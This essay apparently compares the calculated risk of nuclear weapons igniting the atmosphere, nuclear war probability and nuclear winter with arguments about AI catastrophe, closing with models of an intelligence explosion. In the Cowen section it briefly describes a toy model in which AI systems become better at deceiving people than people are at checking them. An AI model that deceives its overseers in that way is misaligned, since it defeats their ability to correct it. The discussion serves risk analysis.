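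Physicists often state very high temperatures as energies, with 1 MeV equal to about 11.6 billion degrees. On the assumptions above, each nucleus gains 0.42 × √T MeV per microsecond at high temperatures, where T is the temperature in MeV. At 10 MeV, the gain is about 1.3 MeV per microsecond.

Air this hot loses energy mainly through radiation. Its electrons have separated from their atoms, and they give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes the fire. Hotter electrons radiate more, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated how hot the nuclei would make the electrons, and from that how much energy the electrons would radiate.

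The losses were larger than the gains at every temperature. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the three physicists called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". This ratio is very large at the temperatures a bomb produces and shrinks as the air gets hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV.

The factor of 1.6 is based on a deliberate overestimate of the gain, although the report's summary calls such a small margin disquieting. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, without telling the experimenters why. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fused less readily than the 1946 calculation had assumed.

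### How much air a bomb would have to heat

The safety factor falls to 1.6 only at more than 100 billion degrees. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, put the temperature of the air around an atomic bomb at roughly a million degrees in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Bethe, 1946). He explained that a bomb contains far more inert material than nuclear explosive, and that the heat spreads through all of it.

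To ignite the atmosphere, a bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air. The helium nuclei from nitrogen fusion travel a long way before they give up their energy, so most of them would escape from a small ball of hot air. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated that the ball would need a radius of at least 57 meters.

Such a ball contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei, and at a temperature of 10 MeV each has an average energy of 15 MeV. Heating the nuclei alone would therefore take 6 × 10³² MeV, the energy of about 23,000 megatons of TNT, or about a million times what the Trinity bomb released. The report also estimated that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy could go into heating the nuclei, because most of the rest would turn into radiation. With that limit, the Trinity bomb's energy was too small by a factor of about a hundred million.

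Hydrogen bombs waste less of their energy in this way, so the 1% limit does not protect against them, as the paper acknowledged. Even so, the largest bomb ever exploded, a 50-megaton Soviet bomb in 1961, released only about a five-hundredth of the 23,000 megatons.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" then supposes that somebody did build a big enough bomb. In a large ball of hot air, X-rays are likely to hit electrons on their way out. The fast electrons pass energy to the X-rays, which carry it off, so the ball cools even faster. This is called the inverse Compton effect. Because of it, no size of ball favors a nitrogen fire, since helium nuclei escape from a small ball and X-rays carry extra heat out of a large one. Bethe had thought of the effect at the Berkeley meeting, where, according to Serber, it wrecked Teller's calculations for the hydrogen bomb. By 1946 Teller was using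 it to show that the atmosphere was safe.

The report concludes that it is unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to spread, and that unlimited spread is even less likely. But its analysis could not rule out that the atmosphere might burn in some less simple way. The report adds that even a fire that went out after a few hundred meters might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. It calls further work highly desirable because the argument is complicated and has little experimental support.

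In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory concluded that no explosion could set off a self-spreading nuclear detonation in the Earth's air or oceans. They found that an ocean with twenty times as much deuterium as the real one could sustain such a detonation, but only if a bomb of 20 million megatons set it off.

### What anyone knew before Trinity

LA-602 is dated thirteen months after the Trinity test, which has led some people to think that the physicists tested first and calculated afterwards. Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, made this claim when drawing a lesson for AI and gene editing. He added that, by one account, Enrico Fermi had put the chance of ignition as high as 10%.

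Bethe told the journalist John Horgan in a 1991 interview that he had worked on the problem in 1942, found ignition "incredibly unlikely", and quickly convinced Teller (Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Serber writes that the question was open for only a few hours. At Los Alamos, Teller then gave the problem to Konopinski, who did a much more thorough calculation. Early in the project, the theorists found that even at 3 MeV, or 35 billion degrees, the reaction would fall short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report on the subject in 1943. Bethe remembered Fermi offering bets on the end of the world just before Trinity, as a joke to relieve the tension.

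Bethe and Serber were recalling events from about half a century earlier, but Teller wrote to Fermi much closer to the time, in October 1945. He told Fermi that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He thought the risk had been greater at Trinity, because then "our conclusions were based [...] on longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to make it look safe by comparison. But his letter confirms that the physicists had reached conclusions before the test, and suggests that those conclusions were less firmly grounded than Bethe later claimed.

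Wiescher and Langanke say that nobody could have called ignition impossible in 1945, because no one had measured how readily nitrogen fuses. They are right that the measurements were missing, but a worst-case calculation doesn't need them if its assumed values really are the worst case. Bethe defended the values used in 1946. He wrote that the main danger in such estimates is a resonance, an energy at which nuclei react unusually easily. He had allowed for the strongest possible resonance, and the result was still many powers of ten short of a chain reaction.

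The physicists at Trinity had Bethe's 1942 estimate and some later work by Konopinski. It is less clear whether they had every number in the 1946 report. A few minutes before the test, James Conant had heard people joking about igniting the atmosphere. When the flash lasted longer than he expected, he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had ignited.

The report probably came out in 1946 for two reasons. The first was public worry about the Navy's plan to test atomic bombs on ships at Bikini Atoll, including one bomb under water. In March, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe about the danger of igniting the sea, and Bethe published his reassurance that same month. The second was that Los Alamos was by then considering much larger bombs, which the wartime estimates might not cover. The report cannot have cleared the Navy's tests to go ahead, because they took place in July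 and it came out in August.

### Compton's three in a million

In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer took Teller's worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Serber remembers a telephone call, but Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* follows Compton's own account, in which the two men went to a lake to talk in secret. The best-known number comes from a magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959. She reported that he had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million. The calculations gave a figure slightly below that, so work continued.

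There are good reasons to doubt this story, which is secondhand and appeared 17 years after the event. Accounts also differ on the number, which Horgan gives as one in three million, nine times stricter. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance whatever of ignition. He told Horgan that Compton had gone on worrying because he had seen neither Bethe's calculation nor Konopinski's better one.

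The physics is a stronger objection than any of these. The 1946 calculation compares two rates, and a safety factor of 1.6 is not a probability. If the theory and the assumptions are right, the air cannot burn, and the chance is zero. Nothing in the calculation could produce a figure like three in a million. Compton may have meant such a figure as a measure of how sure he wanted to be that the physicists had made no mistake, which would have been a sensible thing to ask for. (The physicist Max Tegmark has since named a "Compton constant", for the risk of losing control of AI, after this story.)

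### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, says its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. The extra 9 megatons equaled about 600 Hiroshima bombs.

The designers made a mistake about one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb's fuel. They were relying on neutrons to turn lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses very easily. The neutrons also turned lithium-7 into tritium, which gave the bomb much more fuel than the designers expected, because they had believed lithium-7 would do nothing.

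Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. More than a thousand people received serious doses of radiation, and the eventual death toll is still disputed. *Experiment in Annihilation*, a critical account that draws on newspapers from April 1954, adds that the explosion was too strong for the instruments to record fully and that detectors in London picked up its sound.

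The designers were among the best physicists in the world, knew the stakes, and had good theories, but they still left out a reaction that mattered. The nitrogen calculation also depends on a list of reactions, and it would have looked just as careful if the list had omitted one. Nielsen writes that he is glad they got the lithium wrong and not the nitrogen.

But the two calculations had different purposes. The Bravo designers wanted to predict the yield, so they used their best estimates, which could be wrong in either direction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted to know whether ignition was possible at all, so they used the worst values they could think of. They also had far more room for error. The Bravo forecast was wrong by a factor of two and a half, which was enough for the fallout to irradiate an archipelago, but a fission bomb fell short of the energy needed to ignite the air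 by a factor of millions.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, use Castle Bravo as an example in a paper about risks that experts calculate to be tiny (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*). Their point is that such a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

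P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

The first term is the risk the experts calculated, weighted by the chance that they are right. The second is the risk that remains if they made a mistake.

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and even then we think catastrophe very unlikely, again one in a thousand. Then

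P(X) ≈ 10⁻⁹ + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶,

which is a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of the risk now comes from the possibility of a mistake, and calculating the first term more precisely would not reduce it.

A one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that the top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe a flawed safety review. Before the Brookhaven laboratory started a new particle collider, physicists argued that it could not destroy the Earth, partly because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth is still here. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody is left to observe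 a planet that has been destroyed, so our own survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems to be. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still reassuring, at less than one in a trillion per year.

One objection is that a flaw could also mean the experts overestimated the risk. It could, but when the calculated risk is close to zero, there is almost no room below it, so doubt can only push the estimate up. Doubt of this size would barely change an estimate of 10%. Another objection is that the argument forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. The paper answers that, with no plausible mechanism either way, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out.

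If the nitrogen calculation is sound, ignition was impossible, so the only remaining risk is that the calculation was flawed and the bomb could have ignited the atmosphere. If the chance of a serious flaw was one in a hundred, the chance of ignition given a flaw would have to be below three in ten thousand to keep the total risk under Compton's supposed limit of three in a million.

Whether it was that low depends on the kind of flaw. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of calculation, modeling and theory. An arithmetic mistake, or a missed reaction like the one at Castle Bravo, would almost certainly have left the atmosphere safe, because it would have had to close a millionfold or larger gap to cause ignition. An error of theory is more serious because the safety margin itself may be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of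 its actual age, and he could not have allowed for heat from radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet. Missing the "less simple" way of burning that the 1946 report could not exclude would also have been an error of theory.

The best protection against an error in theory is a second, independent argument, and Bethe offered one in 1946. The elements in air and water are also abundant in stars, whose centers reach about 20 million degrees, much hotter than the air around an atomic bomb. If those elements could react explosively at such temperatures, the stars would have used them up long ago. The most likely reactions, between hydrogen and carbon or nitrogen, take millions of years. Bethe admitted that astronomers knew the temperatures inside stars only from theory, so he treated the stars only as supporting evidence.

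Practical evidence also suggested that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1942 the Berkeley group thought an atomic bomb might ignite liquid deuterium quite easily. Bethe told Horgan that this turned out to be very difficult, and deuterium fuses far more readily than nitrogen. The physicists had badly overestimated how easily a bomb could start fusion, so the atmosphere was safer than they had thought.

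Bethe ended his 1946 article by writing that even scientists who saw a remote chance that theoretical physics was wrong would agree that atomic war was an immeasurably greater danger. A few months earlier, Teller had similarly written to Fermi that the danger of the hydrogen bomb lay in human behavior.

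## Which parts of nuclear danger does the physics of explosions not explain?

Bethe and Teller saw a greater danger in war and human behavior, which their equations do not cover. Physics predicts what a warhead does to a city, but not how likely anyone is to launch one, or whether a nuclear war would kill everyone or only part of humanity.

### Why no law gives the probability of nuclear war

Physicists can predict some chance events very well. Nobody can predict when a particular nucleus of plutonium-239 will decay, but half of any large sample decays in about 24,000 years. Physicists can measure that rate because the nuclei are identical, don't affect one another and come in enormous numbers (a gram contains about 2.5 × 10²¹).

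Confrontations between nuclear powers are few, and no two are alike. People also change their behavior after a dangerous one. After the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line so that their leaders could reach each other quickly.

Strategists' theory of deterrence holds that leaders won't attack a country that can destroy theirs in return. It explains why leaders hold back, but not how often one of them will misjudge an opponent or believe a false alarm. It is also a poor causal theory in the sense used here. Eight decades without a nuclear war fit it, and if one broke out, its supporters could still say that one side's threat had not been credible.

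### Arkhipov and Petrov

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Its officers had lost contact with Moscow and did not know whether war had begun. In the best-known account, from a member of the crew, the captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of using it.

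On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning center when the satellite system showed five incoming American missiles. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered it.

Nielsen credits Petrov and Arkhipov with each stopping a full-scale nuclear exchange, which is more than the evidence supports. Petrov's job was to report warnings, not to launch missiles, and his superiors might have waited for radar to confirm an attack. If B-59 had fired its torpedo, Kennedy and Khrushchev would still have had to decide what to do next.

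In principle, near-misses offer a way to calculate the risk:

annual chance of war = near-misses per year × chance that a near-miss leads to war.

Historians can put only a rough lower limit on the number of near-misses, since some incidents are probably still secret. The chance that a near-miss leads to war is much harder to estimate. Suppose there have been ten serious near-misses since 1945. If each had a one in ten chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war all ten times was 35%. If each had a one in a hundred chance, it was 90%. The annual risk differs tenfold between these two cases, but avoiding war all ten times is less than three times as likely in the safer one.

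The details of a near-miss don't settle how great the danger was either. The Petrov incident shows that a warning system can report an attack that isn't happening, and also that a person can catch the mistake. Counting near-misses also raises a milder version of the problem that Tegmark and Bostrom raised about the particle collider, because if one of these incidents had destroyed the world, nobody would be left to count them. But most nuclear wars would leave survivors to keep records, so this distorts the count less than it would for a danger that kills everyone.

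### From 0.05% to 2% a year

Harvard's Belfer Center says that researchers usually study the risk of nuclear war with formal models, scenarios, wargames and surveys, and that all of these methods have limitations.

The simplest model uses only the historical record. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. If the annual chance of use, p, has stayed constant, the chance of going 81 years without use is (1 − p)⁸¹. That is about one in 5,000 if p is 10%, so p has almost certainly been lower than 10%. But it is 19% if p is 2%, 44% if p is 1% and 92% if p is 0.1%. We can't tell from the record which of these three values is right, and the assumption that p is constant is itself doubtful.

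An event tree, a method that engineers also use for reactor accidents, splits the path to war into stages and multiplies their probabilities. Suppose a grave crisis between nuclear powers occurs once in twenty years, one such crisis in five leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and one such use in five leads to all-out war. Then

0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.002,

or 0.2% a year. If both of the one-in-five chances are really one in two, the result is 1.25%. The tree makes the assumptions visible, but the analyst still has to guess the last two numbers, because no crisis since 1945 has got that far. According to *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a 2019 study of emergency foods, two quantitative models put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year.

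For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, researchers asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters, or 0.24% and 0.05% a year if the risk is spread evenly over about 21 years. In Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a team of forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%.

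The physicist David Gross, a Nobel laureate, prefers to put the risk of nuclear war at about 2% a year, though he calls this figure crude (Particle.news' *Nobel Physicist David Gross Puts Nuclear-War Risk at 2% a Year*). From it he calculates an expected time of roughly 35 years. But 35 years is when the chance that war has occurred reaches one half, and the average wait would be 50 years.

The highest of these estimates is 40 times the lowest, partly because they define nuclear war differently. An annual probability of 0.05% implies a 5% chance of war within a century, while 2% implies an 87% chance. One explosion was enough to correct the forecast for Trinity, but we could not tell from a nuclear war next year whether its probability had been 0.05% or 2%.

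Governments act on such numbers anyway. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), American fears in 2022 that Russia might use nuclear weapons in Ukraine apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later acknowledged that such fears were also part of why Washington hesitated to supply long-range weapons, and said this would hold even if the probability had risen only from 5% to 15%.

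Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that AI forecasts are feelings dressed up as numbers therefore also applies to much nuclear forecasting. Nuclear forecasters do have a partial reference class in the past 81 years and their crises. That record rules out the highest estimates, but forecasters still have to use judgment to choose among the rest.

### From warheads to fires

If the targets are known, physics can largely predict how many people a nuclear war would kill directly. Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has worked on nuclear winter since the 1980s, makes this point in CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a summary of a Stanford lecture. He says deaths from blast, burns and the first burst of radiation are relatively easy to compute and could reach hundreds of millions. Environmental change and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many, but those deaths are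 difficult to predict.

The environmental deaths from a nuclear war would follow a chain of events in which warheads start fires, soot from the fires rises and blocks sunlight, the ground cools, crops fail and people starve. In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies committee assessed, at Congress's request, how well scientists understand each step. The committee ran no models of its own, and radioactive fallout was outside its remit.

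The first link is a guess about how many warheads commanders would fire and at what targets. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than now exist. The committee proposed scenarios with 2,000, 400, 150 and one, and assumed countries would fire about half their arsenals and keep the rest in reserve.

The physics of explosions explains the start of the second link, from warheads to fires. The heat of a nuclear explosion can ignite materials kilometers away. The blast wave then arrives and may blow the flames out, bury them under rubble, or start new fires by damaging buildings and gas lines. The committee found that scientists do not understand well how the blast and the fires interact, and that they know less about the fuel in cities than about the fuel in forests.

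The effect on the climate depends most on whether the fires merge into a firestorm, a single column of rising hot air that can carry smoke very high. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) gives the usual conditions for a firestorm, which come from the fires of the Second World War. At least 1.3 square kilometers must burn, with half the buildings on fire at once, little wind, and at least 40 kg of fuel per square meter. Hiroshima had a firestorm but Nagasaki did not, probably because of its uneven terrain.

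### How much soot rises?

Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but in the stratosphere, above the weather, soot can stay for years. Sunlight heats it, and the warmed air around it carries it higher. So the cooling depends on how much soot the fires make and how high it goes, and two groups of scientists disagree about both.

They studied the same imaginary war, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs over the other's cities. Toon, Alan Robock and their colleagues estimated the soot by multiplication. In simplified form,

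soot = A × F × b × e × s,

where A is the area burned, F the fuel on each square meter, b the share of the fuel that burns, e the soot from each kilogram burned, and s the share that rain does not remove. They assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometers, as at Hiroshima, and estimated the fuel from population density. The answer was 5 million tonnes, or nearly 4 kg for every square meter burned. They put this soot into a climate model at altitudes of 9 to 13.5 km, and most of it reached the stratosphere within a couple of weeks. The result was the coldest average surface temperatures in a thousand years.

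Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires instead of assuming their results. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), they report that the fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot. Nearly all of it stayed below about 12 km, where rain removed it much sooner than if it had risen higher. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter, and the effects on global temperature were small and faded into normal variation after five years.

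The two totals are fairly close, but the Los Alamos group made two choices that pushed its total in opposite directions. It modeled a suburb of Atlanta, partly because good data were available and partly because a weapons laboratory did not want to pick a foreign city as a target. The suburb had less than a tenth as much fuel per square meter as the Indian and Pakistani cities in the other study. But the group also assumed that all the carbon in the burning fuel became soot, and later said this had exaggerated the amount of soot by a factor of 10 to 100.

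Robock and Toon replied that the worst case is a firestorm, and that a suburb with so little fuel could not produce one. They also objected that the simulation covered only 40 minutes, whereas the fires at Hiroshima and Hamburg lasted for hours. Their third objection was that the simulation assumed dry air and so left out the clouds that form over large fires. Water vapor condensing in these clouds releases heat that can lift the smoke, which is how smoke from Canadian wildfires reached the stratosphere in 2017.

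In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos group conceded that its simulation had not produced a firestorm and that the effect of clouds needed more research. It argued that firestorms are unlikely in dense Indian and Pakistani cities anyway, because concrete buildings collapse into rubble that burns poorly. When it reran the simulation with 72 times as much fuel, the fire produced only about six times as much soot because it ran short of oxygen. If both of the group's corrections are right, the total soot is between 0.2 and 2.2 million tonnes, less than half of Robock and Toon's figure.

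A third study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), simulated individual smoke plumes and fed their soot into a climate model. According to ZME Science, the study found cooling of 1 to 1.5 °C if dense city districts burned, and little or no effect if only suburbs did. This suggests much of the dispute is about what would burn, which researchers could investigate by surveying buildings and testing modern materials.

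Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, explains the disagreement partly by who employs the scientists. University and civilian researchers mostly predict severe cooling, which would make a nuclear first strike suicidal. Scientists at the weapons laboratories, which benefit from an assertive nuclear policy, mostly doubt that the cooling would be severe. Ross criticizes the laboratories more, but he grants that neither side is politically neutral. Motives are a reason to check a model's assumptions carefully, but we can't infer from them how high soot rises. The National Academies committee largely avoided ranking the studies, and a United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

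In the 1980s Edward Teller argued that there were too many uncertainties to know whether nuclear war could cool the climate, though he did not directly dispute that it could. He called the astronomer Carl Sagan, who was warning of nuclear winter, a "propagandizer". Today's skeptics about AI catastrophe often make the same point about uncertainty, and anyone who finds it decisive about AI should ask what it would imply about nuclear winter.

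### Cooling, crops and famine

The next link, from soot to cooling, is the best understood. When the Los Alamos group put 5 million tonnes of soot at the altitude Robock and Toon had chosen, it got a similar change in climate. Both groups used the same climate model, so this was not an independent check, but it shows that they disagree about the soot going into the model, not about its effect on the climate. *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) put 150 million tonnes of soot into two climate models, and the global average temperature fell by more than 8 °C in both. At the coldest point of the last ice age, the global average was about 5 °C below today's.

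The National Academies committee called the ability to simulate the climate "relatively robust" but found that war scenarios, fires, ecosystems and society are much less well understood. It also noted that the uncertainties build up from one link to the next. A good climate model can't make up for a bad estimate of soot. *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar* (Piacente, 2026) describes a simulation of a nuclear conflict on the border between Ukraine and Russia, in which the northern hemisphere cools by about 1 °C in the first year and the disruption lasts about six years. But the modelers started from 5 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, so their results don't show whether that much would get there.

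The best-known estimate of the resulting famine comes from Lili Xia and colleagues (2022). They used simulated weather in models of crops and fisheries to work out how many people each country could feed.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
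| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is a war between Russia and the United States with its allies. The countries in the study had 6.7 billion people in 2010, the year the data come from. Three to four years after the war in the last row, crops yield about 90% fewer calories. That war also involves more than twice as many warheads as the largest scenario the National Academies committee proposed.

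The last column depends heavily on how people behave. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries stop trading food, that people eat half the grain they now feed to livestock, and that each country gives some of its people just enough to live on and the rest nothing. Under those assumptions, 47 million tonnes of soot would leave 2.5 billion people without food. Xia and colleagues also calculated that there would be enough for everyone, even with that much soot, if the world shared its food equally, wasted none of it and ate all the crops it now feeds to animals.

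Xia and colleagues also left out factors that could raise or lower their estimate. Farmers might switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses, and people might eat seaweed. But farmers might also lack fuel and fertilizer, and more ultraviolet light would reach their fields. Nobody can check the estimate against experience. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* notes that there are no empirical data on how severe a nuclear winter would be.

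### Mass death and extinction

Even in the worst row of the table, more than a billion people still have food. In the simulations, wheat in Australia does comparatively well, and New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. In *Extinction of the human species*, a research review, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) judge that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would badly weaken humanity's ability to cope with other threats. Toon goes further, saying that the number of deaths could approach the world's population, though even then some people would survive.

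A war that left survivors could in principle still be an existential catastrophe if humanity never recovered. None of these models is designed to predict whether the survivors would rebuild their societies over the following centuries.

A weapon designed to kill everyone would make extinction depend more on physics again. In 1950 Szilard described hydrogen bombs salted with cobalt and projected that a small number could make the whole world uninhabitable. As far as anyone knows, no country has built such a bomb, and Nielsen doubts that these bombs would be as destructive as Szilard expected.

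### How much of the contrast with AI remains?

Someone who accepts all of this can still reply that nuclear weapons are in a different class. Physicists have tested the mechanism many times, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki show what it does to people. We know without a climate model that a few hundred warheads on large cities would kill tens of millions. The disagreement is about how much worse than that a nuclear war would get, whereas with AI, people still disagree about whether the catastrophe could happen at all.

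That reply is right about mass death, which would give governments ample reason to control nuclear weapons even if the theory of nuclear winter were wrong. But it doesn't support the claim that nuclear *existential* risk rests on a tested theory. Hiroshima and Nagasaki can't confirm the later steps in the chain, because two burning cities made far too little soot to test a prediction of global famine. They also don't settle whether a nuclear strike would start a firestorm, the step that matters most to the soot dispute, because Hiroshima had one and Nagasaki did not.

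Premise 1 of the objection holds for the mechanism but not for occurrence. It holds only in part for extent, because one link is well understood but the links on either side of it rest on disputed simulations and guesses about behavior. A skeptic who rejects talk of extinction from AI because nobody has a tested theory covering every step from the trigger to the last death should, by the same standard, reject talk of extinction from nuclear war. Some skeptics would readily do so. They would then be making a narrower and better argument, that nuclear weapons can certainly kill hundreds of millions of people and nobody has shown that AI can.

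If the case for nuclear extinction is weaker than people assume, the nuclear and AI dangers look more alike, but none of this is evidence that AI is dangerous.

The Los Alamos group and its critics disagree about the answer, but they largely agree that they would need to measure how much fuel modern cities contain, how much of it would burn, and how high the smoke would rise. Scientists can do that work without a war. There is no such list of measurements for the probability of war, and in that respect nuclear forecasters are not much better off than people who forecast AI catastrophe.

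## Is there a causal theory of AI catastrophe?

In May 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen went on the podcast EconTalk and challenged people who fear extinction from AI to produce an "actual mathematical model" of how the world would end. He said he had asked many well-informed people for one, and as far as he could tell, nobody had built one in about 20 years of serious discussion. A forum post from that year, *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, quotes his comparison with COVID and climate change, where people may dislike the models but can examine their assumptions and test them against data. The episode description that Cowen (2023) reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* adds that he finds the worriers too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

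A reader of the forum post built a small model and sent it to Cowen. In it, AI systems become better aligned with human wishes at first, then rapidly worse once they are better at deceiving people than people are at checking on them. Cowen and the model's builder agreed that it was cool but not evidence. They were right, because the builder picked every number in the simulation, so it can only show what follows from those choices.

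Cowen's own examples are less complete than he suggested. Epidemiologists could calculate how fast COVID would spread if people behaved as before, but they were much worse at predicting how people would behave. Climate scientists can say how much a given quantity of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, but not how much people will emit. Similarly, physics explains a nuclear explosion but not the decision to launch. A fair version of the challenge would therefore require tested theory about the technical steps to an AI catastrophe and allow judgment about the human ones.

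### When would AI progress feed on itself?

The most mathematical candidate is a theory of the intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But an explosion may not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the one before.

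Economists have a standard model of research that can settle the matter in principle. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the research effort that goes into improving it. The growth rate of A is

(dA/dt)/A = c × R^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress gets when research effort increases, and β measures how much harder each advance makes the next one. With a fixed number of human researchers, R stays the same while A rises, so growth slows down.

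Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If better software halves the computing needed to run one AI researcher, the same computers can run twice as many. Research effort then rises in proportion to A, and putting A in place of R gives

(dA/dt)/A = constant × A^(λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate keeps rising as the software improves. This condition is usually written as r > 1, where the returns parameter r = λ/β is the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r is 2, doubling the effort eventually quadruples the software's capability, which supplies four times as many AI researchers. If r is one half, doubling the effort improves the software by only about 40%, and growth slows.

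*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition this way. The paper's coauthors include Hinton, Bengio, and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How r differs from k

The condition looks like the one for a nuclear chain reaction, which grows when k exceeds 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky has used a nuclear pile to illustrate how AI might take off. Grace explains that the analogy concerns what happens inside a single pile. As someone adds uranium, little happens until the pile reaches critical mass, and then the reaction starts to grow much faster than anyone assembled the pile. AI might likewise improve slowly until it is good enough at AI research, and then improve very fast.

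People easily confuse this with the nuclear jump in explosive power. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, but the best explosive was 4,500 times as effective by 1945 and 5 million times by 1960. Grace attributes that jump to the switch from chemical to nuclear energy, because nuclear energy is far larger and nature has no source in between. She sees no obvious counterpart in AI. So the history of the bomb gives no reason to expect AI to arrive as abruptly, even if the pile is a good analogy for self-improvement.

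The pile is also an imperfect analogy. A chain reaction dies out when k is below 1, but AI keeps improving at a falling rate when r is below 1. A pile with k slightly above 1 grows at a steady exponential rate, which AI software would already do at r = 1. Saying that r is above 1 is a stronger claim than saying that a reaction has gone critical, because it means that each doubling takes less time than the last.

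A closer match to k is the "recursive reproduction number" in Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. It is

χ × a ÷ σ,

where a is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later AI research, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and makes it into the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds of development. The threshold doesn't depend on how fast the field is moving, so a company could make rapid progress below it, or cross it without noticing. Several companies could also be below the threshold individually and above it together if they learn enough from one another, much as two pieces of uranium that are each too small to explode can form a critical mass.

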